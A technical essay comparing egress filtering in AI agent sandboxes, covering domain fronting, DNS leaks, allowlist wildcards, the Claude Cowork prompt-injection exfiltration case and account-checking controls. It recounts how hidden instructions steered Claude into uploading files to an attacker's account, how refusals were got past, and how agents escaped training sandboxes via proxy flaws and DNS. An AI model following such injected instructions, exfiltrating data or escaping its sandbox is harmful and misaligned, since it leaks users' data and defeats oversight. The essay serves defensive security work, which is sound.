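GitHub's firewall decrypts traffic only if the operator turns interception on. Vercel's firewall decrypts it only for domains where the operator has written a rule that changes, forwards or answers requests. Such a rule can overwrite the Host header with the approved hostname, so every request reaches the provider under that name, whatever the client wrote. This stops fronting only on the domains where the operator applies it, and the operator has to do so domain by domain. Operators can also limit a rule to requests that meet certain conditions, but other requests then pass through unchanged, so Vercel advises leaving conditions off any rule that serves as a safeguard.

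Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials the agent never sees, but the setting adds no content filtering. For stronger guarantees, Anthropic tells operators to supply their own decrypting proxy. Once traffic goes to that proxy, Claude Code no longer applies its domain lists, its approval prompts, or its check for hostnames that lead back to the user's own machine. The operator's proxy has to handle all of these as well as compare the hostnames.

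Docker's position is harder to establish because the product has changed. The version built into Docker Desktop decrypted HTTPS by default, but operators could turn on a bypass mode for software that refused the proxy's certificate. The proxy then passed that traffic through without decrypting it. Docker said the proxy couldn't detect domain fronting in this mode, which implies that it could otherwise. But on the same page, Docker warned, without limiting the warning to bypass mode, that fronting may get past the filters and that this is "inherent to HTTPS proxying". A decrypting proxy can compare the two hostnames, so the problem isn't inherent to every proxy. Docker didn't say whether its proxy compared them.

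Docker has since deprecated the Desktop commands in favour of a standalone program called sbx. *Isolation layers* describes sbx's network filter but doesn't mention a bypass mode or fronting. The sbx proxy appears to decrypt at least some web traffic. Docker says on its blog that the proxy terminates TLS, and according to Docker's *Local policy*, a rule can match the method, path and query of a web request, which for HTTPS requires decryption.

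An operator would still need to ask Docker whether the proxy refuses a request whose hostnames differ, and whether the transparent proxy decrypts anything. In the release notes for version 0.54.0, from 16 November 2026, Docker says the program's help text now explains the limits of blocking by hostname when an allowed host and a denied one share an IP address.

### What gets through by default

A user who never writes an allowlist gets very different protection from each product. GitHub's firewall refuses every destination that the operator hasn't listed. Vercel's default policy admits the whole public internet, and the operator has to choose a stricter one. (A policy with nothing in it blocks everything, which is the safer way round.)

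Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, the list of approved domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the first time a command needs a new domain. If the user answers "don't ask again", the host stays approved in future sessions. Sites the user permanently approved for Claude's web-fetching tool also go on the list, although the user may have meant only to let Claude read them.

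In auto mode, where a second model replaces most of the prompts, Claude instead names the hosts that each command needs. The second model reviews them, and its approval lasts only until the command finishes. This keeps the list short, but an agent compromised by a prompt injection may be proposing its own exceptions for the second model to review.

Claude Code has gaps unrelated to hostnames. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, commands run without the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to rerun it outside the sandbox, and an existing rule that approves the command also approves the rerun without a prompt. One permission mode skips prompts and allows connections to hosts that aren't on the list. Anthropic documents these gaps and provides settings that close them, but the operator has to know to use them.

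Docker has dropped its old default for sandboxes on a user's own machine. The Desktop version allowed all web traffic except to private and local addresses. It called this "allowlist mode" and the stricter alternative "denylist mode", the reverse of the usual meanings. The current program prompts the user to choose one of three presets. Open allows all TCP traffic, Balanced allows a prepared list of common services, and Locked Down allows nothing until a rule permits it. Under Balanced and Locked Down, the proxy blocks unlisted destinations and asks the user about them.

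A preset from an earlier installation stays in force without a prompt, so long-standing users should check theirs. Docker's hosted sandboxes have a separate policy, and the *Network policies* documentation for that platform lists Open and Balanced as ready-made choices.

Balanced is probably the preset that matters most. University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends it as the starting point for every sandbox, to be widened project by project. That is more sensible than starting from an open network, but its allowlist is long, covering AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Docker concedes that the defaults include broad wildcards, some of which cover many services besides the AI ones they are there for, and advises users to remove entries they don't need. An earlier version of Docker's *Local policy* records that Balanced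 had also gained a wildcard for a large cloud provider's file storage.

AWS explains that a wildcard like that, when it covers all of AWS's own services, also admits public storage buckets and other endpoints that AWS hosts for its customers. AWS recommends private connections to its services instead, but the sample allowlist in the same guide contains the wildcard. An agent can reach a stranger's storage without fronting because the storage's hostname is already approved.

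| Product | Where the filter runs | What it goes by | Decrypts HTTPS? | Admitted by default | Vendor's position on fronting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A proxy on the user's machine, outside the sandbox | The hostname the client gives the proxy | No, except with an experimental setting | Everything while the sandbox is off; once on, new hosts normally need approval | Could reach hosts outside the list |
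| Docker Sandboxes | A proxy on the host, outside the virtual machine | The destination, and for web traffic parts of the request | Apparently for at least some web traffic | Depends on the preset the user chooses | Warned about it for the replaced version |
| GitHub's firewall | A proxy in a separate container | The hostname given to the proxy, or the SNI | Only if the operator turns it on | Nothing | Not among the known limitations |
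| Vercel Sandbox | The host, outside the virtual machine | The SNI | Only for domains with special rules | Everything | Not prevented by default |
| AWS AgentCore with Network Firewall | A firewall in the customer's cloud network | The SNI, or the Host header if unencrypted | Only if the operator turns it on | With the guide's settings, only listed domains | Manipulated names could get past the rules |

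### Documented limits, software defects and real leaks

The warnings about fronting describe products that are working as designed, not defects that an update could fix, so a patch is unlikely to come soon. The weakness goes away only if the filter starts to decrypt traffic or the CDN refuses the request.

A gap in DNS filtering can be a defect or a documented limit. In June 2026, a vulnerability notice reported that Docker's allowlist didn't apply to DNS lookups, so code in a sandbox could hide data in them and send it out (stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* reproduces the notice). This was a defect because Docker had promised that only approved web traffic could leave. Docker's *Default security posture* now says that the sandbox's DNS service enforces the network policy. Vercel's firewall also leaves DNS unrestricted if a policy approves address ranges but no domains. Vercel documents this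 as a limit, warns that code can use the lookups to send data out, and tells operators which policies avoid it.

stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, most of which don't concern outgoing traffic. One from October is close to the subject of allowlists. Untrusted code could cause a request to an approved service to be accepted under an attacker's account rather than the user's, exposing whatever data the request contained. The hostname was right throughout.

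Anthropic also tightened Claude Code's filter in version 2.1.284. The proxy used to connect to whatever address an approved hostname resolved to, even if that was the user's own machine. It now refuses hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, unless the user has approved the address too. Anthropic describes this as a change in behaviour, not a vulnerability fix.

Leaks in practice have mostly taken other routes. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts that agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems reached the open internet in spring 2026 through previously unknown flaws in the package proxy, their only permitted way out. In September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. In the Claude Cowork case, data went to an attacker's account on an approved domain.

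None of these incidents involved domain fronting. Anthropic, Vercel and AWS all say that sandboxed code could use it, but none reports an agent that did. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), a post on Vercel's blog, lists the kinds of bypass that recent security research has found, and fronting is not among them. The list includes DNS left open, an empty allowlist that admitted everything, a hostname that two components read differently, and a trusted package service turned into a relay.

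This is only weak evidence that agents don't use fronting. A filter that doesn't decrypt traffic would record a fronted request as an ordinary connection to an approved host, so an operator could have had such a leak without knowing. If agents aren't using fronting, they have probably found something easier. They are unlikely to lack the ability, since fronting has been publicly documented for more than a decade and the agents in Green's account were finding flaws that nobody had documented.

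### Whether a hostname filter is a layer or a boundary

Docker told Docker Desktop users to treat network policies as "one layer of security, not the only layer", and AWS calls SNI filtering the first of several layers. On this view, the limits above are acceptable because nobody should rely on the filter alone.

There is a good case for having that layer, which puts little burden on the operator. Even the simplest hostname filter would have refused the outside server that received the credentials in Anthropic's red-team exercise. It would also block the attack in GitHub's own example, in which a malicious comment tells the agent to send an access token to an attacker's site. Getting past the filter by fronting usually takes a fairly determined attacker, because it requires a suitable CDN and an agent that will produce an unusual request.

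Vendors sometimes claim more for the filter than this. Vercel's page explaining fronting also says the firewall can let untrusted code handle user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated". One Vercel announcement said that compromised code can't exfiltrate data, while *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* says only that network policies reduce the risk, which is accurate. Docker's *AI governance* says that because the rules are enforced outside the sandbox, the agent "can't change or bypass them". Running the proxy on the host does stop the agent from changing the rules, but whether the agent can bypass them also depends on what the proxy checks, as Docker's older warning acknowledged.

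Anthropic opens its documentation by describing the sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces, and says much further down that it is not a complete isolation boundary. Both statements are defensible, because the operating system forces a command's traffic through the proxy, but the proxy can't tell who receives an approved request. Still, a reader who stops after the first paragraph will wrongly think the isolation is complete.

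Tuttle argues that egress controls are part of the security boundary, not an addition to it. A virtual machine can work perfectly while the code inside sends private data to a stranger, so getting past the network filter can amount to escaping the sandbox. This seems right about the consequences. By that standard, the mismatch between SNI and Host header that Vercel documents for its default filter is a hole in the security boundary.

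The access that products give an agent because they have a network filter matters more than what vendors call the filter. In one of Claude Code's modes, sandboxed commands run without asking the user because the sandbox is meant to contain them. Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside its virtual machine, and GitHub's firewall lets the agent read every file that its user can. These choices are reasonable if the aim is to protect the computer. But once the agent has read confidential data, the network filter may be the only control left, in which case it acts as a security boundary even if the vendor doesn't describe it that way.

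Losing the approval prompts may not matter much, since Claude Code users approved nearly all of them anyway. But the operator should assume that the filter checks only hostnames when deciding what data to put in the sandbox. That is enough for a public code project, while a customer database needs a filter that decrypts traffic or fewer approved destinations.

Vercel shows a way to cut the number of allowed destinations. The sandbox starts with an open network while trusted setup code downloads packages and data. The operator then blocks everything except the AI service before any untrusted code runs, opens one storage location at the end to save the results, and closes the network again. The sandbox can no longer reach the package registry when a prompt injection could exploit it, so it doesn't matter which CDN the registry uses. The AI service usually has to stay on the list because the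 agent can't work without it.

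## Claude Cowork: data sent to an attacker's account on an approved domain

In the Claude Cowork case, data left through the AI service. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The code can read a folder the user has chosen and can contact only approved domains. These have to include the domain of Anthropic's API, which programs use to send requests to Claude. In Cowork's first version, the program that directs the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, so blocking the API would have stopped Cowork from working.

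Anthropic describes the leak in general terms. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key, which identifies the customer account a request belongs to. Anyone can create an Anthropic account, and this key belonged to the attacker's. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's servers using the attacker's key. The egress proxy found the destination on the allowlist and let the request through, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

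### From the first report to the fix

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found the flaw before Cowork existed. Anthropic had recently allowed Claude's code interpreter, which runs code on Anthropic's servers during a chat, to make network requests. Anthropic called the default setting "Package managers only", but the first entry on the list of approved domains was its own API. *Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude send a user's private data, including earlier chats, to an attacker's account. The API accepted files of up to 30 MB, and an attacker could have Claude upload several.

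Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger argued that the default network settings were a security vulnerability because an adversary could exploit them. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic changed its position after Rehberger published the findings. By 30 October, it had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

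Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview about eleven weeks after Rehberger's report. Two days later, on 14 January 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrated the same flaw in Cowork. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the earlier problem but had not fixed it. In the demonstration, Claude uploaded a confidential loan document that included parts of Social Security numbers, and no one had to approve the upload. The model was Claude Haiku, but in a separate test PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records.

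Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to keep sensitive files away from it and to look out for suspicious actions. PromptArmor thought this was unfair to people who aren't programmers. Anthropic more or less agreed in its May 2026 account of the leak and the fix, which says that a non-technical office worker shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands and that Cowork therefore needs a boundary that is always on. Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, had reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine and change how it interacts with the API.

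That account largely supports Rehberger's view of the problem. It traces the leak to the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, while the standard components around it worked as intended. Its claim that defences inside the model couldn't have helped, because they had nothing unusual to catch, seems too strong. Embrace The Red reports that Claude often refused the hidden instructions, apparently because an API key in a document looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually got past the refusals, so the model's caution made the attack less reliable but didn't prevent it.

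### Why this was not domain fronting

In the Cowork case, unlike in a fronted request, the DNS lookup, the SNI and the Host header all named the real destination, Anthropic's API. A CDN that refuses mismatched hostnames would have accepted the request, and so would a decrypting proxy that only compares the SNI with the Host header.

Checking the domain did not reveal whose account the request used, because that depended on the API key inside the encrypted request. Even a proxy that decrypted the request would have needed a way to identify which account this user's requests were supposed to go to.

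The attack also requires less than fronting does, because an ordinary account and upload are enough. It leaves little evidence. Anthropic notes that once hidden instructions steer an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. An operator who searches the egress log for unfamiliar destinations won't find any.

### The allowlist entry as a "capability grant"

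Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a destination filter, a list of domains that Claude may contact. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function reachable through it. Cowork needed the API to get Claude's responses, but the allowlist entry for the API also let code in the virtual machine upload files to any Anthropic account.

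The case is good evidence that trusting a domain's owner isn't enough, since Anthropic both ran the API and built the sandbox. Anthropic already knew that approving a broad domain might let data out, but it apparently hadn't thought of its own API as one. In October 2025, the month of Rehberger's report, it listed this risk among the sandbox's limitations in its Claude Code documentation, with a code host as an example of a broad domain.

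Because an allowlist entry is a capability grant, it can become riskier even when nobody edits it. If a provider adds file storage to an API, every sandbox that allows the API's domain can immediately reach the new storage. An operator who reviewed the entry a year earlier approved fewer functions than the agent has now.

An allowlist entry makes a function reachable, but most services refuse an upload without a valid credential, and in this case the attacker supplied one. What an entry permits therefore depends partly on which credentials the agent can obtain, including any that a stranger has put in a document. Keeping the operator's own credentials out of the sandbox, which Anthropic recommends for other good reasons, wouldn't have prevented this leak.

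It is also hard to act on. A code host or cloud provider offers far more functions than an operator can realistically review, and a hostname filter can't allow some and block the rest. The operator has to remove the domain from the allowlist, find a narrower hostname, or use a filter that inspects the requests.

### The proxy inside the virtual machine

Anthropic kept its API on Cowork's allowlist and added a check on the account. Each virtual machine receives its own session token, which has limited rights and which Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's credentials. The user's main credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry that machine's token, so it rejects requests that use a key an attacker has hidden in a file.

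Only one credential is correct, so the proxy doesn't need to detect malicious keys. Rehberger suggested essentially the same rule for the code interpreter in an October 2025 blog post, which recommended that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic put this check on the user's computer. It also runs the API and can see every key that arrives, but nothing about the request looked wrong on its servers. The request had a valid key and asked to store a file in that key's account, as any customer's upload does. Anthropic says that a request from Cowork looks the same on its servers as one from any other API client. Only a check in the virtual machine can detect that the request started there, in a session that belongs to somebody other than the key's owner.

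The sender's IP address probably wouldn't have shown the servers which requests came from the virtual machine. Cowork runs on the user's own computer, so its requests share a home or office address with other programs, and a colleague in the same office may have a good reason to use a different Anthropic account. The servers could have enforced the rule only if something close to the virtual machine had identified its requests.

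This explanation is less convincing for the code interpreter, because Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the API and is better placed to connect the two. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* still listed the API among the code interpreter's approved domains. It also still warned that hidden instructions could trick Claude into leaking data, and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. The API's presence on the list doesn't show that the original gap is still open, because the fix for Cowork left it there too. But the documentation doesn't mention an account check, so customers can't tell from it whether the code interpreter has one.

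The fix has limits in Cowork too, because the account check, as Anthropic describes it, covers only Anthropic's own API. Pluto Security, which examined Cowork's internals, lists a code host and package registries among the other approved domains, and each has its own accounts. Pluto also points out that Claude's web search doesn't go through Cowork's egress controls, which Anthropic documents but users can easily miss.

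The proxy's position is also a compromise. Pluto found that Cowork filters destinations on the host, outside the virtual machine, and that the inside of the machine is permissive by design. The proxy runs inside, so it has less protection from the agent's code than it would on the host. If the proxy failed, the host's filter would still block unapproved domains, but it wouldn't block traffic to an attacker's account on an approved one.

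### When an approved server contacts another server

Cowork's proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address. Many online services can download a page or image from a link that a user provides. When an approved service does this, the connection starts outside the sandbox, so the egress filter never handles it.

In October, Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* on research showing that code in Vercel Sandbox could send data out by making an approved server contact another server. The approved server's owner may not know this is happening.

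Checking the account doesn't necessarily help, because the agent may be able to trigger the second connection while using the correct account. Anthropic tells operators who give an agent credentials for an approved domain to make sure the agent can't use the domain to trigger other network requests. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for an operator who doesn't run the service and may have no way to find out what its servers will fetch.

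### Five entries on an example allowlist

Suppose a company's coding agent fixes bugs in a private project and has an allowlist with five entries. The agent needs the model API to run, the code host to fetch and return its work, and the package registry to install software. The fourth entry is a wildcard that somebody added so the agent could download test data from the company's cloud storage. The fifth is a supplier's documentation site, where the public can't open accounts or upload anything.

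| Entry | Who can hold an account behind it | Who could receive the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | Any customer of the AI company | The holder of whichever account the request uses |
| Code host | Anyone who signs up | Anyone with access to the repository, or everybody if it is public |
| Package registry | Anyone who signs up to publish | Anyone who can download the package |
| Storage wildcard | Any customer of the cloud provider | The owner of any storage space whose hostname fits the wildcard |
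| Single-owner site | Only the supplier | The supplier and the companies that host its site |

Four of the five entries could let a stranger receive data at an approved hostname. A check like Cowork's would limit the model API entry to the company's own account, but it would help less with the code host. The agent usually has a legitimate credential there, and it could use the company's own account to put private code in a public repository. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns of this and adds that an attacker can use pages on a code host to give the agent further instructions.

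The operator therefore needs to control which repository the agent can write to as well as which account it uses. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a separate GitHub proxy that does this for the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers. GitHub API requests reach only the repositories attached to the session, and the agent can push changes only to the branch it is working on. These limits make the allowlist entry much narrower for a private project, but anyone can read the branch if the project is public.

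Package registries are easy to overlook because most people only download from them. PromptArmor points out that a large public registry accepts packages from anyone with a free account, so a prompt injection could make an agent publish confidential data as a package. The name "Package managers only" makes the default list sound safer than it was, because even apart from Anthropic's API, the list contained services that store what strangers upload.

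A company that keeps its own copy of the packages should check that the public registry is no longer on the allowlist. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, setting up a private mirror for Python packages in Claude Science, Anthropic's application for researchers, removes only the public Python registry from the sandbox's allowlist. GitHub and the registries for other languages stay on the list. A user or administrator can also add the removed domains back.

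The storage wildcard is the worst entry on the list because, like the one in AWS's sample allowlist, it allows traffic to other customers' storage. PromptArmor adds that a wildcard for a provider's whole domain may also cover virtual machines, which customers can name themselves. In that case, an attacker can run a server behind an approved hostname. Tightening the other four entries achieves little while this one remains.

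How narrow the replacement can be depends on where the provider puts the name of the customer's storage space. If the name is part of the hostname, the operator can approve that hostname alone. If the name appears only in the path, after the hostname, all customers share one hostname, and a filter that reads only hostnames can't tell their storage apart. Claude Science's sandbox blocks the shared hostnames of several large storage services, with no override for users or administrators, but it lets users approve a storage space that has its own hostname. It also blocks file-upload and messaging services that accept data without an account.

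Other products, including one of Anthropic's own, have looser defaults. In July 2026, the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions contained wildcards for whole cloud platforms, along with code hosts and registries. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a similar setting in another coding agent, "Common dependencies", which automatically allows a large cloud provider's domain. The vendors presumably do this because build tools download files from many cloud addresses and a shorter list would break them. But an operator who accepts the default has approved every customer of those providers as a possible recipient of data.

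The supplier's documentation site is the only entry that comes close to showing who finally receives the data. Data the agent sends there might be stored in the supplier's server logs, which an outside attacker normally can't read, but the operator still has to trust the supplier. PromptArmor advises against approving the personal website of someone without a long public record if the agent handles sensitive data.

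The operator should also check that the public can't submit anything there. PromptArmor describes a well-known document service that also hosts forms, where an attacker can create a form and an agent can fill it in without logging in. Only the recipient needs an account in that case, so the operator has to check who can set up a place to receive data behind the approved hostname, as well as which accounts the agent can use. On the documentation site, only the supplier can do this, provided that the site's CDN refuses fronted requests.

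## Controls that check the account as well as the hostname

An operator who can't rely on a CDN to refuse fronted requests can refuse them at the sandbox, with a proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic. That wouldn't have stopped the Cowork leak, in which every hostname was correct. To stop such a leak, the operator needs a control that checks whose account or storage a request is for. The big cloud providers offer such controls for their own services. For other services, the operator has to use narrower rules, keep secrets out of the sandbox, or give the agent less network access.

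### How an intercepting proxy compares the hostnames

TLS should make interception impossible, because the client checks the server's certificate and rejects impostors. An intercepting proxy works only because someone has told the client to trust it. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, describe the usual procedure, which in an agent sandbox goes like this:

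1. Before the agent starts, the operator creates a signing key and adds the matching certificate to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities.
2. When a program in the sandbox connects to a website, the proxy answers in the website's place. It makes a certificate for that hostname on the spot and signs it with the operator's key.
3. The program recognises the signature and completes the handshake with the proxy.
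4. The proxy decrypts the request and inspects it.
5. If the request passes, the proxy opens a second TLS connection to the real website and forwards the request.

By the fourth step, the proxy may have read three hostnames: the one in the client's tunnel request, the SNI and the Host header. To stop domain fronting, the proxy requires all three to match and be on the allowlist.

The proxy has to compare the names on every request, since a client can send many requests over one connection. CDNs can't require the names to match, because browsers reuse connections for sites that share a certificate. A sandbox proxy can, because it generates the certificates itself. If each certificate covers a single hostname, a browser that follows the standard will open a separate connection for each site, so requiring a match should break very little.

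The proxy can also choose the address it connects to, as Tensorlake's does. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a production system that combines this with interception.

GitHub's comparison of its firewall's two modes also lists a slight slowdown as a drawback of interception. With interception on, the firewall can log full web addresses and filter by them, which helps to detect data leaving through them. The comparison doesn't mention checking that the hostnames match. Decryption makes that check possible but doesn't perform it, so an operator who turns on interception to stop fronting should test whether the proxy checks for a match.

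### What interception costs

Installing the certificate is fiddly because programming languages and tools look for trusted certificates in different places. simedw's system needs five separate settings. If one is missing, some program reports a TLS error, and it is tempting to fix this by turning off certificate checking. simedw warns that agents are very good at finding such fixes. Turning off checking may not let the agent out of the sandbox, but the code it writes can end up with checking disabled.

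Some programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only a preset certificate or key. They reject the one an intercepting proxy presents, and no setting will fix that. Durumeric and colleagues found that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pinning check when the certificate came from an authority that an administrator had installed, so the problem is mostly with other programs that do their own checking. An operator can exempt their traffic from interception, as in Docker's old bypass mode, but the proxy then can't insert credentials for the exempted hosts.

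Interception also exposes everything the agent sends and receives to the proxy. In *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020) object that a custom trusted certificate gives full access to the contents with little oversight. They would prefer a proxy with limited rights, such as one that can read requests but not change them, or read the web address but not the body. Researchers have proposed many such schemes, but according to the survey, the general-purpose ones don't work well for any particular use. The privacy objection is weaker in a sandbox than in an office, because usually no employee is browsing there and the operator can already read the agent's files. But a proxy shared by many agents collects all their secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking.

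The client also can no longer check the website's identity directly. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that the client can verify only its connection to the proxy and must trust the proxy to verify the connection to the website. If the proxy does not verify it properly, anyone who can redirect the proxy's traffic can impersonate an approved site and receive the agent's data.

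Older TLS interception products often made connections less secure. Durumeric and colleagues examined nearly eight billion TLS handshakes at Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare. Of the connections that network devices had intercepted, 62% were less secure as a result and 58% were severely vulnerable. They also tested 12 corporate products. With default settings, 11 exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws such as failing to validate certificates correctly. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, found four products that didn't validate certificates at all and three that used pregenerated ones, which is dangerous because other customers may hold the same signing key.

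These tests are at least eight years old and covered office equipment, so they don't show that today's sandbox proxies are unsafe, but they are a good reason to test one before relying on it. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) still calls interception controversial, but its own proxy runs on the same computer as the client and follows the recommendations of Durumeric and colleagues. Many agent sandboxes also keep the proxy on the same machine, so the decrypted traffic doesn't have to cross a network.

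### Why matching hostnames don't identify the tenant

A proxy can compare all the names to confirm that a request will reach an approved hostname, but this check doesn't identify which of the host's customers will receive the data. simedw notes that approving an AI company's API approves "every model, every operation, every credential" there.

Decryption helps if the request identifies the customer in a form the proxy can read, such as the name of a storage space in the path. Blaxel's *Domain filtering* describes rules that allow only paths beginning with a given name. The proxy simplifies each path before comparing it, so a request can't start with the approved folder and then reach a folder outside it. But Blaxel calls the feature a preview that isn't ready for production and warns that programs that ignore the proxy settings bypass the filter, so for now the rules protect better against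 mistakes than against attacks.

A proxy usually can't tell from an API key who owns it. It can compare the key with one it knows to be correct, as Cowork's proxy does, but it would need the provider's customer records to recognise every account that belongs to a company. The more general controls therefore rely on the provider to check the account.

### AWS endpoint policies

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* sets out rules meant to ensure that only trusted identities use trusted resources from expected networks. Endpoint policies are the most useful of these for an agent that runs in a company's private network on AWS. An endpoint is a private connection from that network to an AWS service, and its policy determines which requests may pass.

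The policy can check which organisation owns the credential in the request and which owns the resource, such as a storage bucket. An organisation here is the group of AWS accounts that a company manages together. AWS describes two leaks that show why both checks matter. In one, a developer uses company credentials to upload data to a personal bucket set up to accept them. The credential is legitimate, so only the check on the bucket stops the upload. In the other, the developer brings personal credentials into the company's network and uses them to copy data to a personal account. The check on the credential stops this leak, which is essentially the Cowork leak with an employee in place of the agent.

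The policy has to name the company's own organisation. AWS's *Perimeter overview* warns against a rule that only requires the credential and the resource to belong to the same organisation. An attacker's own credential and bucket would satisfy that rule.

A company can also use rules, which AWS calls service control policies, to stop its own identities from accessing outside resources, wherever they connect from. These rules don't restrict an attacker's credential, because it belongs to a different organisation. If a prompt injection supplies that credential, the endpoint policy has to block the request.

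AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies* explains that an endpoint allows full access until the customer writes a policy for it. Endpoints for services run by other companies, and for AWS services that don't support these policies, always allow full access. AWS documents support separately for each service, so the operator has to check each one the agent uses.

An endpoint policy also applies only to requests that pass through its endpoint. If the sandbox's allowlist contains a wildcard for AWS storage, the agent may be able to reach the same service over the internet, where the policy doesn't apply. The operator needs to remove the wildcard as well as write the policy.

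Most companies will need exceptions, such as for a partner's bucket or for data that an AWS service keeps in its own buckets. AWS advises naming the partner's account in the exception as well as the bucket. If the exception names only the bucket and the partner deletes it, somebody else can create a bucket with the same name and receive the data. Strangers can sometimes claim abandoned CDN hostnames in a similar way.

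### Google VPC Service Controls

In Google's version, the customer places projects and private networks inside a service perimeter and specifies which Google services the perimeter protects. According to Google Cloud, a virtual machine inside the perimeter can use a storage bucket that is also inside but can't reach one outside. Copying between two buckets fails if either is outside.

This check is separate from Google's ordinary permission system, so permission to use an outside bucket shouldn't be enough to get a request across the perimeter. Google lists compromised code among the threats the perimeter is meant to address, and an agent that follows an attacker's instructions is similar.

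The perimeter covers only some of Google's own managed services. It doesn't block other companies' services on the internet, so the operator still needs an allowlist for those. Google provides a restricted set of addresses that can keep the agent from calling Google services the perimeter doesn't support. Google also lets customers keep an inspected route to all its APIs over the internet, but the operator then has to control the accounts on that route some other way.

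The perimeter has gaps even for supported services. Google says that the perimeter doesn't fully control metadata, such as bucket names, and recommends using the permission system to control it. Google Cloud's *Supported products and limitations* notes that the perimeter also doesn't fully cover some file storage, because it doesn't check reads and writes over NFS and SMB, two common file-sharing protocols.

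A trial mode allows requests that the perimeter would otherwise block, and logs them. This seems particularly useful for agents, whose operators often don't know in advance which services a task will use.

### Microsoft tenant restrictions

Microsoft designed tenant restrictions to control which other organisations' accounts employees can sign in to from a company device. A tenant is an organisation's directory of accounts. According to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, the employer's proxy, device or network service tags sign-in traffic to identify the employer and its policy. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, reads the tag and refuses accounts from organisations that the policy doesn't allow.

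Checking sign-ins isn't enough if someone has already signed in elsewhere. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who obtains an access token, a temporary credential, on another device and then brings it onto a company device. The key hidden in the Cowork user's folder arrived in a similar way, and Claude could use it without signing in. Microsoft therefore offers a second level, data plane protection, which applies the policy when someone uses a token to reach data. This level, which Microsoft still labels a preview, also blocks anonymous access to certain shared files, forms and meetings.

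The policy's coverage depends on how the company attaches the tag. A corporate proxy must intercept TLS to attach it, and provides only the sign-in check. Managed Windows devices can get both the sign-in check and data protection for SharePoint Online, Exchange Online and Microsoft Graph (the API for data in Microsoft's online services). Microsoft's network service, Global Secure Access, works on any operating system, but Microsoft says it protects data only in Microsoft Graph.

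A Linux sandbox behind an ordinary company proxy therefore gets the weakest version of the control, which would probably miss a token planted in a document. None of the options covers a token that someone copies in and uses with a third-party application.

All this comes from the three providers' own documentation, which describes what the controls are supposed to do. The 2023 fronting test showed that a provider's countermeasure may not be in place on every server. An operator can easily check whether a control works by opening a second account and trying to send harmless data to it from the sandbox.

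Each control also works only for its own provider's services, so none of them can check who owns a repository on an unrelated code host or an account at a package registry.

### Credential masking in Claude Code

Credential masking deals with a different threat, the theft of the operator's own secrets. In Claude Code, the operator lists the files and environment variables that contain secrets. Anthropic explains that sandboxed commands then get only a placeholder, which changes each session. When a command sends the placeholder to a host the operator has named for that secret, the proxy swaps in the real value. If a prompt injection makes the agent send the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string.

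The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret inside the encrypted request, so masking needs Claude Code's experimental TLS setting. Without it, the placeholder reaches the service and the login fails, but the secret isn't exposed. AWS clients use the secret to sign requests, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so the proxy signs these requests again with the real secret. By default, it rejects the few kinds that it can't re-sign.

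The protection masking provides depends on how the operator configures it. If the operator doesn't name any hosts for a secret, the proxy inserts the secret in requests to every approved domain. Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets, so any secret the operator doesn't list stays readable. Masking also applies only to sandboxed shell commands, so the operator has to restrict Claude's file-reading tool separately. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to a secret file instead of masking it, so programs that need the file won't work in the sandbox.

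Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, a malicious project could make the proxy send a real secret to a host the attacker chose.

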